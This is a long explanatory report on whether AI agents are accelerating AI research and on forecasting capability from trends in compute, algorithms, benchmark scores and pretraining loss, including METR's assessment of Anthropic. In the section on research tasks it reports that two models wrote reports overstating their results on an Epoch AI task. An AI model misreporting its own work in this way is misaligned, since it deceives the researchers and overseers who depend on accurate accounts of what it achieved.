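If the data-centre boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, Furman's model predicts that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, which would not be a recession. Losses among lenders could make the damage worse, and Van Nieuwerburgh warns that the new forms of finance make it hard to see who would bear those losses.

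## Growth in research, by people and by AI

AI developers spend much of the money they raise on research, which accounts for most of Anthropic's spending on compute. AI agents now do part of this research, so better models may help produce better ones. How far this speeds up progress depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and on whether agents can work around a shortage of compute for experiments.

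### Papers, people and experiments

The oldest measure of research effort is the number of papers. In 2023 Mario Krenn and colleagues found that the number of AI papers posted each month on arXiv, a site that hosts papers before peer review, had doubled about every 23 months, or grown 1.44× a year. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, grew 1.27× a year, from 3,240 in 2017 to 21,575 in 2025.

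Paper counts are a poor measure of progress because papers differ so much in value. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer alone accounted for 72% of the gain in efficiency, yet the paper that introduced it counts the same as any other. Companies also keep many of their best methods secret, and AI has made papers easier to write. According to Epoch AI, 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, but only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

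Staff numbers are a closer measure of research effort, but developers rarely publish how many of their employees do research. Anthropic's 5,300 employees, for example, include salespeople and lawyers. The LessWrong user dprkay guesses in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) that the number of researchers working on model capabilities grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year.

Compute for experiments has probably grown faster than that. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose 1.8-fold between 2024 and 2025. If each dollar bought 1.49 times as much computing speed, its research compute grew about 2.7-fold. The total includes final training runs, but they are a small part of it.

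### Why each gain takes more research

More research does not bring proportionally more progress. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Economists describe this with a model that Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, published in 1995. Applied to AI, it is:

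growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer needs half as much compute for the same result. R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below one, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The exponent β sets how much harder each gain makes the next one.

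Progress stays steady only if R^λ grows as fast as A^β. Over a long period of steady progress, we can therefore estimate the returns parameter, r, from the total growth of each:

r = λ/β = ln(growth in A) / ln(growth in R)

For chips, A can stand for the number of transistors, which grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014 if it doubled every two years. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, so the returns parameter is ln(3,000,000)/ln(18), or about 5. That growth in researchers amounts to only 7% a year, so the slowdown is less severe than the 18-fold figure suggests.

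The same calculation for AI gives very uncertain results because estimates of algorithmic progress vary so much. Assuming research effort has doubled every year, r is 1.6 if methods improved 3× a year and 0.4 if they improved 1.3× a year, as the most sceptical estimates suggest.

### When automated research speeds up and when it fades

The value of r matters most if AI agents do all the research. If the number of chips is fixed and methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many agents, so research effort R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ is larger than β, or equivalently, if r is greater than one.

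The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Gain after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | 4× |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 8× |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 68× |

When r is 0.5, the extra agents don't make up for the rising difficulty, and progress slows. When r is 2, each doubling takes about 30% less time than the one before. The formula then implies infinitely many doublings within 41 months, though real progress would reach some other limit first.

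The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) disagree in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, because progress can still fade after full automation if ideas get harder to find fast enough. They also show that what they call self-sustaining acceleration could begin before automation is complete. In this state, AI speeds up its own progress even if the number of human researchers and the amount of training compute stop growing.

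Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI is to this point. In their model, the acceleration sustains itself if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents came out. The best score on the index has risen about 14 points a year. At that rate, research would have to become about seven times as productive each year for the acceleration to sustain itself, but a 9% gain per point makes it a little over three times as productive.

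This rough calculation relies on what engineers believe about their own productivity, and the researchers think the 9% has been rising. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) lists several reasons why an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data and compute, but finds none of the evidence overwhelming. Agents could also get much better at research without improving as much at other work, and the economy would then change less than the test scores suggest.

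### Can more labour replace scarce compute?

The calculation behind the table assumes that research effort depends only on the number of agents. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and every chip that runs an agent is one that cannot run an experiment. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research effort as a combination of experiment compute K and labour L:

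R = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ sets the importance of compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, sets how easily labour can replace compute. The table shows the growth in research effort when compute is fixed and both inputs have equal weight.

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 4.3× |
| 100× | 2.0× | 10× | 30× |
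| Unlimited | 2× | no limit | no limit |

If σ is below one, compute sets a ceiling that adding agents cannot raise. Progress could then accelerate without more compute only if ideas got easier to find as methods improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is above one, acceleration still requires r to be greater than one. If σ is exactly one and both inputs have equal weight, r has to be greater than two.

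Either answer is plausible. Researchers with plenty of time can choose experiments more carefully and test ideas on small models first. But some ideas work differently at a large scale, so researchers eventually have to test them on large models.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their budgets between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose. This suggests that compute easily replaces labour, with an estimated σ of 2.58. But the largest models also grew, so the cost of an experiment close to their size rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a larger share of their budgets on such experiments. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of these experiments it could run, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model does not allow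 negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

The data are too limited to choose between these estimates. There are only 27 yearly observations, from four companies, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful, since final training runs seem to take only a small part of OpenAI's compute, and what the company counted as training may have included many experiments.

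The small-model tests in the second version also become more useful if researchers learn to extrapolate from them better. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, a company can run a thousand times as many. Such a constant advantage doesn't change σ. But if agents became steadily better at predicting large runs from small ones, the effect would be similar to adding experiment compute, and the model doesn't include this effect.

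### How much AI speeds up researchers

AI developers' researchers are using AI far more than they did a year ago. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured in dollars, was doubling roughly every month. In a chart from OpenAI, described by Willison (2026), the median researcher's use rises from close to nothing in February to about $150 a day in June and $600 a day in late August. These figures are based on the prices a customer would pay, so OpenAI's costs are probably much lower. Even so, another year of monthly doubling would bring the figure to about $2.5 million per researcher per day, so the growth has to slow soon.

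Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the increase still implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's total output, provided each line is as useful as before. In one common economic model, an eightfold increase in code would double the output of a researcher whose work is one-third coding (8^(1/3) = 2), and multiply it by 2.8 if coding is half the work. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

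Researchers' estimates of the gain from AI vary widely. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in the spring and found that the typical respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 and their speed by three. Anthropic staff reported a gain of around four times with Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of the company's largest model, and later informal reports put the gain at about twelve times.

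An experiment would be more reliable than a survey, but it has become hard to run. METR used to give programmers a set of tasks and allow AI on a random half of them. In February 2026, METR said the results no longer gave a clear answer because 30% to 50% of the programmers were holding back some tasks they did not want to do without AI, and some of the keenest users did not take part. The experiment therefore missed much of the work on which AI helps most, and probably underestimated the gain from AI.

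### Tests of AI on research tasks

Another approach is to give agents a research problem and no human help. METR did this with the NanoGPT speedrun and measured each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget above which people make more progress than the agent for the same money. Interviews with two leading contestants suggested that a person needs about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,400, to make training 1% faster.

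METR started its agents from a record of about 86 seconds and let them spend more than $10,000, mostly on experiments. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000. The best agents therefore matched people up to a speed-up of about 1.2%, roughly the improvement made by a typical record in the contest, and fell behind after that. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but METR found no improvement when it timed their final programs again. METR judged that only about 70% of the changes made by even the best models were good enough for the contest to accept.

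METR compares this to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the ones it can reach, so running it twice does not yield twice as many, while a person with a ladder is slower but can keep going. The test does not show how much a person and an agent could do together. The estimated horizon may also be too short if other people's agents had already found the easiest improvements.

In October 2026 Epoch AI set a task that required more invention. Two models had to come up with a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are a weaker test of whether AI can invent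 such a method.

Both of these tasks have a score that a program can check, but much research does not. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that tests with checkable answers therefore provide little evidence about full automation. Peter Kirgis and colleagues tried a different method in July 2026, giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of compute, then asking the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of work. Two papers are a very small sample, but METR's *Notes* describes a similar pattern in ordinary programming, where maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written bug fixes that passed the automatic tests.

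Agents that fail at a whole project may still speed it up a great deal. A researcher whose agents write the code, run the experiments and draw the charts has much more time to choose questions. Epoch AI has split AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current models automate each one. To find out how much this automation helps, we have to look at whether developers' models are improving faster.

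### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published the most detailed evidence on this question in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, the equivalent of two and a half people working full time. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on training compute, test scores and staffing. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

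METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models the company has not released. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025.

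The figure depends on how one analyses the scores. Other reasonable choices gave between 1.1 and 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, which METR says may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7. He adds that the public models alone, without unreleased ones, could show a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the scores well. On that reading, progress still sped up, but by less.

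According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this or the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

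If METR is right, AI must speed up researchers by far more than twofold, and Cotra (2026) calculates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If methods normally improve 10× a year and physical compute grows 5×, effective compute, the product of the two, grows by 1.7 orders of magnitude a year. For that rate to double to 3.4 while physical compute grows no faster, methods must improve by 2.7 orders of magnitude a year, which is 2.7 times as fast as before.

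Cotra uses a range of two to three times. If labour and experiment compute are equally important and σ is one, research effort is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour must become 4 to 9 times as productive. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the necessary gain, perhaps to tenfold. This is roughly what Anthropic staff report, but the agreement is weak evidence, because another value of σ would give a very different answer. Cotra also stresses that a tenfold gain means each researcher working ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would duplicate some of each other's work.

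Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the result also counts against the most extreme view in the dispute over compute, which is that extra labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. The result does not test the more moderate view that a shortage of compute would limit progress to several times today's pace. Davidson also notes that progress may still depend on methods that work only at larger scales. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in the next 12 months, but Anthropic removed its analysis of several possible ones.

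### The case for a delayed effect of reinforcement learning

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, gives an explanation that does not require AI to have sped up research. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when reasoning models appeared. That acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed nothing similar at the time. Anthropic's own scores began to rise about twice as fast only in late 2025.

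Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and then improved at a steady rate. If coding agents had doubled the pace on top of the gain from reasoning models, the best scores should now be rising four times as fast as before 2024, but they are not. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic started large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because the agents were not yet good enough.

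This explanation fits the public scores well, and METR thinks other factors helped to start Anthropic's acceleration. But it does not by itself explain why Anthropic's scores began to rise faster only about eight months after the company released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. Anthropic may have needed that time to scale up its reinforcement learning, but it has not published the compute figures that would show this. Both explanations could also be partly right, with reinforcement learning starting the acceleration and coding agents keeping it going.

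Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that if agents had doubled the pace at Anthropic, they should have had a similar effect at OpenAI, whose models are not far behind. OpenAI's November report shows that its researchers' token use has risen about 900% since July, while the number of experiments per researcher has almost stopped growing, as one would expect if compute for experiments were scarce. But agents could also help by choosing better experiments, which would not show up in the number of experiments, and OpenAI's pretraining loss did start to fall much faster in early 2026.

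### What data would decide between them

The most useful evidence would be how the efficiency of Anthropic's pretraining has changed over time, because reinforcement learning does not directly affect it. If Anthropic now reaches a given loss with much less compute than its earlier rate of progress would predict, something other than reinforcement learning must have sped up its research. If pretraining has improved at the old rate and all the acceleration has come from later stages of training, nostalgebraist's explanation becomes much more likely.

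It would also help to know how much compute each company used for reinforcement learning on each model. If reinforcement learning caused both accelerations, each should have followed a large increase in that compute, after a similar delay. The effect should also wear off, because companies can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning only until little is left in pretraining. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share of compute at leading companies may already be too high to double again. If progress stayed twice as fast for another year or two while that share held constant, it would be hard to explain without help from AI.

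Neither kind of data would rule out ordinary growth in research effort. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring. One called it the biggest cause of the acceleration, and the other called it one of the two biggest. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask developers to publish how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running agents, and what share of their technical advances AI produced. A company could go further by giving new models to randomly chosen research teams a few weeks before the others, then comparing how many of each group's ideas ended up in the next model.

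Anthropic already has much of this information and showed some of it to METR. It described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The figures that would best show outsiders why Anthropic is moving faster could also help its competitors speed up. The cause matters because one threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is met when progress is twice as fast as before and the increase is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic said in its share-sale filing that it might soon reach this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

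## Forecasting capability from trends in the inputs

Forecasters of AI capability usually start from the inputs, because compute has grown more steadily than test scores and companies announce new data centres years in advance. They project physical compute and the gain from better methods, multiply the two to get effective compute, and use a scaling law to convert that into pretraining loss. Then they judge what a model with that loss could do. If AI speeds up research, methods will improve faster than past rates suggest, and the forecast has to allow for this.

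### A four-year forecast, step by step

If the compute used in leading training runs keeps growing 5× a year and methods improve 3× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year, or about 50,000-fold in four years (15⁴). Physical compute may grow only 2.5× a year once leading developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips. Effective compute would then grow 7.5× a year, or about 3,200-fold in four years.

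The scaling law gives the next step. If a developer splits its compute in the best way between parameters and tokens, the avoidable part of the loss is proportional to

C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the corrected constants, the exponent is −0.1784. Avoidable loss would therefore fall to 14% of today's level under the faster forecast and 24% under the slower one. For a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about the size of GPT-6 Astra's, the law predicts a loss of 1.861. Four years later, the loss would be 1.826 under the faster forecast and 1.830 under the slower one.

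Nobody knows what a difference of 0.004 in loss would mean for a model's abilities. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

A forecaster can avoid this step by relating compute directly to test scores, as Ho and colleagues did. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score, and their central estimate works out to roughly nine ECI points for each tenfold increase in effective compute.

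| Growth in physical compute per year | Gain from methods per year | Effective compute after four years | Rise in ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 50,000× | 41 points |
| 2.5× | 3× | 3,200× | 31 points |
| 5× | 10× | 6.3 million× | 60 points |
| 2.5× | 10× | 390,000× | 49 points |
| 2.5× | 1.5× | 200× | 20 points |

Claude Fable 5, which had the highest score in June 2026, scored 36 points above the original GPT-4 of March 2023, according to Epoch AI. Halving the growth of physical compute leaves a developer after four years with a sixteenth of the effective compute it would otherwise have had, but reduces the gain in ability by only a quarter.

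Most of the uncertainty comes from methods. Epoch AI's range for growth in physical compute is 4× to 6× a year, and over four years the total at the top of that range is about five times the total at the bottom. Its range for methods is 2× to 50× a year, and the total at the top is about 390,000 times the total at the bottom. In the small models that Patel and Han trained, newer data brought a gain of 1.51× a year and newer designs 1.24×. Together these multiply to about 1.9× a year, which is below Epoch AI's range for methods. The conversion to ECI points is also uncertain. Estimates from different generations of Meta's Llama models range from five to 11 points per tenfold increase, so the first row could be between 24 and 53 points.

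The table also treats physical compute and methods as independent, but some methods help more in larger runs. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. If all methods depended on scale this much, slowing physical growth to 2.5× a year would also lower the gain from methods to about 2.8× a year, and the four-year total would be 2,300-fold instead of 3,200-fold. If they depended on scale as strongly as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM does, the total would be about 1,100-fold.

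We can also work backwards from scores to inputs. The best ECI score has recently risen 14 points a year, which would take a 39-fold yearly increase in effective compute. If physical compute provides a factor of five, methods must provide a factor of about eight. That is close to Epoch AI's best guess of a factor of 10 for all stages of training, but that guess draws partly on the same test scores, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

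### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI fixes the ECI's scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. These are some of the models that had the highest score when they came out:

| Model | Date | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
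| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Scores jumped when the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, then rose by 14 points a year instead of six. o1-mini scored nearly seven points higher than the best earlier model, more than a year's progress at the old rate.

The size of a point on the ECI depends on the model Epoch AI fits to the scores. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 may not represent the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. On an S-shaped curve, equal steps in ability might raise the chance of success from 50% to 73% and then to 88%. A straight line on the ECI chart therefore does not prove that ability grows steadily.

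Developers also choose what to train their models on, and researchers choose new tests partly based on what current models do poorly. According to the post, this means two measures can show the same acceleration because they share a fault. Small differences between models' scores also mean little. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.5 Pro, but the intervals around their scores overlap almost completely.

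Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. They fitted each curve to only the early data, checked how well it predicted the following months, then added another observation and repeated the test. This method judges forecasts better than checking how closely a curve fits past data, because a flexible curve can fit old scores well and still predict badly.

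Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on three of the four measures. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so the test supports an acceleration but doesn't show whether it is continuing.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. Its tasks give a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the work developers have trained reasoning models to do. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The other three measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

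### Time horizons

METR expresses ability in hours of skilled human work, which are easier to interpret than points. It times people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If b is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

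METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3× a year. It noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points for this. *METR Time Horizons* describes a later update in which the horizons of 2025 models doubled about every 3.5 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 10× growth a year. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

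The forecast depends heavily on which of these rates is used. A horizon of 27 hours that doubled every seven months would reach about 3,100 hours in four years, or a year and a half of full-time work. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 280,000 hours, or 140 years of full-time work. METR could not check the second forecast with its present method, because no one could time people on tasks that long.

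Performance on long tasks is already hard to measure. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's older task set had few very long tasks, and that researchers had often guessed the human times for these instead of measuring them. The central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results after allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. An error that grows with task length would also make the doubling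 time wrong. This could happen if, for example, METR found more skilled people for its harder tasks and so underestimated how long those tasks take.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that the tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were all almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could have exaggerated progress while models' horizons were in the lower range, but it cannot explain the fast growth since March 2025, when the best horizon was already about an hour.

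METR has begun to add tasks that require more judgement, and the models do worse on them. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how employees use AI inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating from ECI scores, Naam calculates that the best model in September should have succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of 26.7 hours. In the companies' data, the task length for 80% success was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. When Naam compared the same models, the extrapolated lengths were still 33 and 41 times too high. The task length at OpenAI also grew much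 more slowly between June and October than forecasters would have expected.

Part of the gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's November measurement reached 27 hours at 50% success, and the task length at 80% must be shorter. Real work also includes vague and impossible requests, an objection that Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of requests were impossible, no model could succeed 80% of the time at any task length. The level of the companies' figures is therefore hard to interpret, but their slow growth is better evidence against a simple extrapolation, provided employees kept making similar requests.

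### OpenAI's pretraining losses

Test scores have to be rescaled or replaced as models improve, but a company can measure pretraining loss on the same text for years. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that loss is the best guide to progress, both because of this consistency and because predicting text is equivalent to compressing it. A token to which a model gives probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to store, so a model that predicts better can store the same text in less space. Pachocki proposed that companies use loss to set common limits on development, and published OpenAI's own figures.

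In Cotra and Denain's fit, the loss of base models (models after pretraining and before reinforcement learning) falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The fit leaves out an internal model that OpenAI had not released. Other reasonable fits make the later fall four to ten times as fast as the earlier one, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

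At the faster rate, the loss fell by about 0.12 in nine months, nearly twice as much as in the previous three years. The effective compute this required depends on how much of the loss no model could remove, which is unknown for OpenAI's code. The figures in the table rest on the assumptions that the loss was 0.88 at the break and that the exponent for web text also applies to code.

| Loss no model can remove | Increase in effective compute, previous three years | Increase, nine months after the break |
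|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5× | 8× |
| 0.7 | 6× | 470× |

At 15× a year, effective compute grows about 7.6-fold in nine months and 3,400-fold in three years. If the loss that no model can remove is 0.5, the fast period was close to normal. In both rows, the slow years before it were far below normal.

This supports gw's explanation that OpenAI fell behind in pretraining and then applied two years of improvements at once. The losses of individual models also fit this explanation. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from work done after pretraining. gw adds that five or six months passed between the first improved model and GPT-6.2. Since the largest runs are thought to take three or four months, OpenAI had time for another, larger one.

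Larger training runs alone could explain much of the fall in loss. GPT-6 Astra used nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, almost 50 times Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-4. Better methods would have reduced the loss further, but we cannot separate the two effects without knowing how much compute was used to train each model.

AI assistance probably did not start the acceleration, because the typical OpenAI researcher hardly used coding agents in February 2026, and OpenAI must have developed the methods for that month's models earlier. Researchers' use of agents grew quickly over the next six months, so agents may well have contributed to the later models.

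The break could also be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord has raised this possibility and that OpenAI had only a small amount of text for the test. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and may not have corrected the figures for this. If each new token covered 5% more code, the loss per token would rise by about 5%, or 0.045, which would hide two years of progress at the old rate. This change came in 2024, so it could make the earlier period look too flat, but it would not explain why the loss began to fall quickly in 2026.

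### Anthropic's curve and the missing jump in ability

On 4 December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the losses of the company's models. According to 机器之心, they go back to the first Claude model in 2023 and include unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than earlier ones and a clearly higher ability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released.

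Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes can be compared. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. A clearer speedup at OpenAI is what one would expect if it was catching up on delayed work. But a delay at OpenAI cannot explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster, since Anthropic had no flat period.

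Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index sped up in early 2026 when OpenAI's loss did. The reverse had happened two years earlier, when reasoning models raised test scores while the loss hardly moved. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures, which use Anthropic's version of the ECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
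| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 scored 12 points less than o3 despite having a much lower loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had about the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving long problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Suppose a model makes a mistake once in every 1,000 tokens on average, any uncorrected mistake ruins its answer, and a problem takes 10,000 tokens to solve. It will solve the problem less than once in 10,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning teaches it to notice and correct 99% of its mistakes, it will succeed about 90% of the time.

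In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers use a similar idea to explain why trends in loss and ability differ. According to Techkoll, they hypothesise that a model's ability depends both on its base model and on how well it uses a large number of output tokens. OpenAI improved the use of output tokens most in 2024 and 2025 and the base model most in 2026, so the combined score could rise steadily throughout. If they are right, the fall in loss in 2026 did improve the models, but it replaced a source of progress that was fading. The hypothesis would be easier to test if OpenAI gave its old and new base models the same reinforcement learning and compared their scores.

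Loss is also easier to manipulate than it seems. Kaplan warns that a developer can change its measured loss by altering how it trains the model or formats the test text. A company that had promised to stay above a certain loss could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the measure leaves out.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have predicted the inputs to AI more accurately than its capabilities. In a 2025 report on AI in 2030, Epoch AI extrapolated the growth of training compute and projected investment of hundreds of billions of dollars and data centres drawing gigawatts of power. The largest data centres already draw more than a gigawatt, and the nine companies that TrendForce follows are expected to invest nearly $1 trillion in 2026.

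The same report extrapolated trends in test scores to forecast that by 2030 AI would write complex scientific software from a description, help mathematicians turn sketches of proofs into formal ones, and answer open-ended questions about biology experiments. The forecast for mathematics was far too cautious. According to a Techkoll headline, by December 2026 an OpenAI model had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a famous open problem, which goes well beyond formalising a proof that a mathematician has sketched.

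The largest training runs have grown more slowly than the trend. If they had grown 5× a year after Grok 4, the largest would have used about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra used about a third of that, though xAI may have done a larger run for Grok 5 without publishing its compute. Ability still kept rising at 14 points a year. If physical compute only doubled over those 14 months, the earlier conversion implies that methods improved about 35-fold, so a forecaster who had known the exact size of the largest run would still have underestimated the models' ability.

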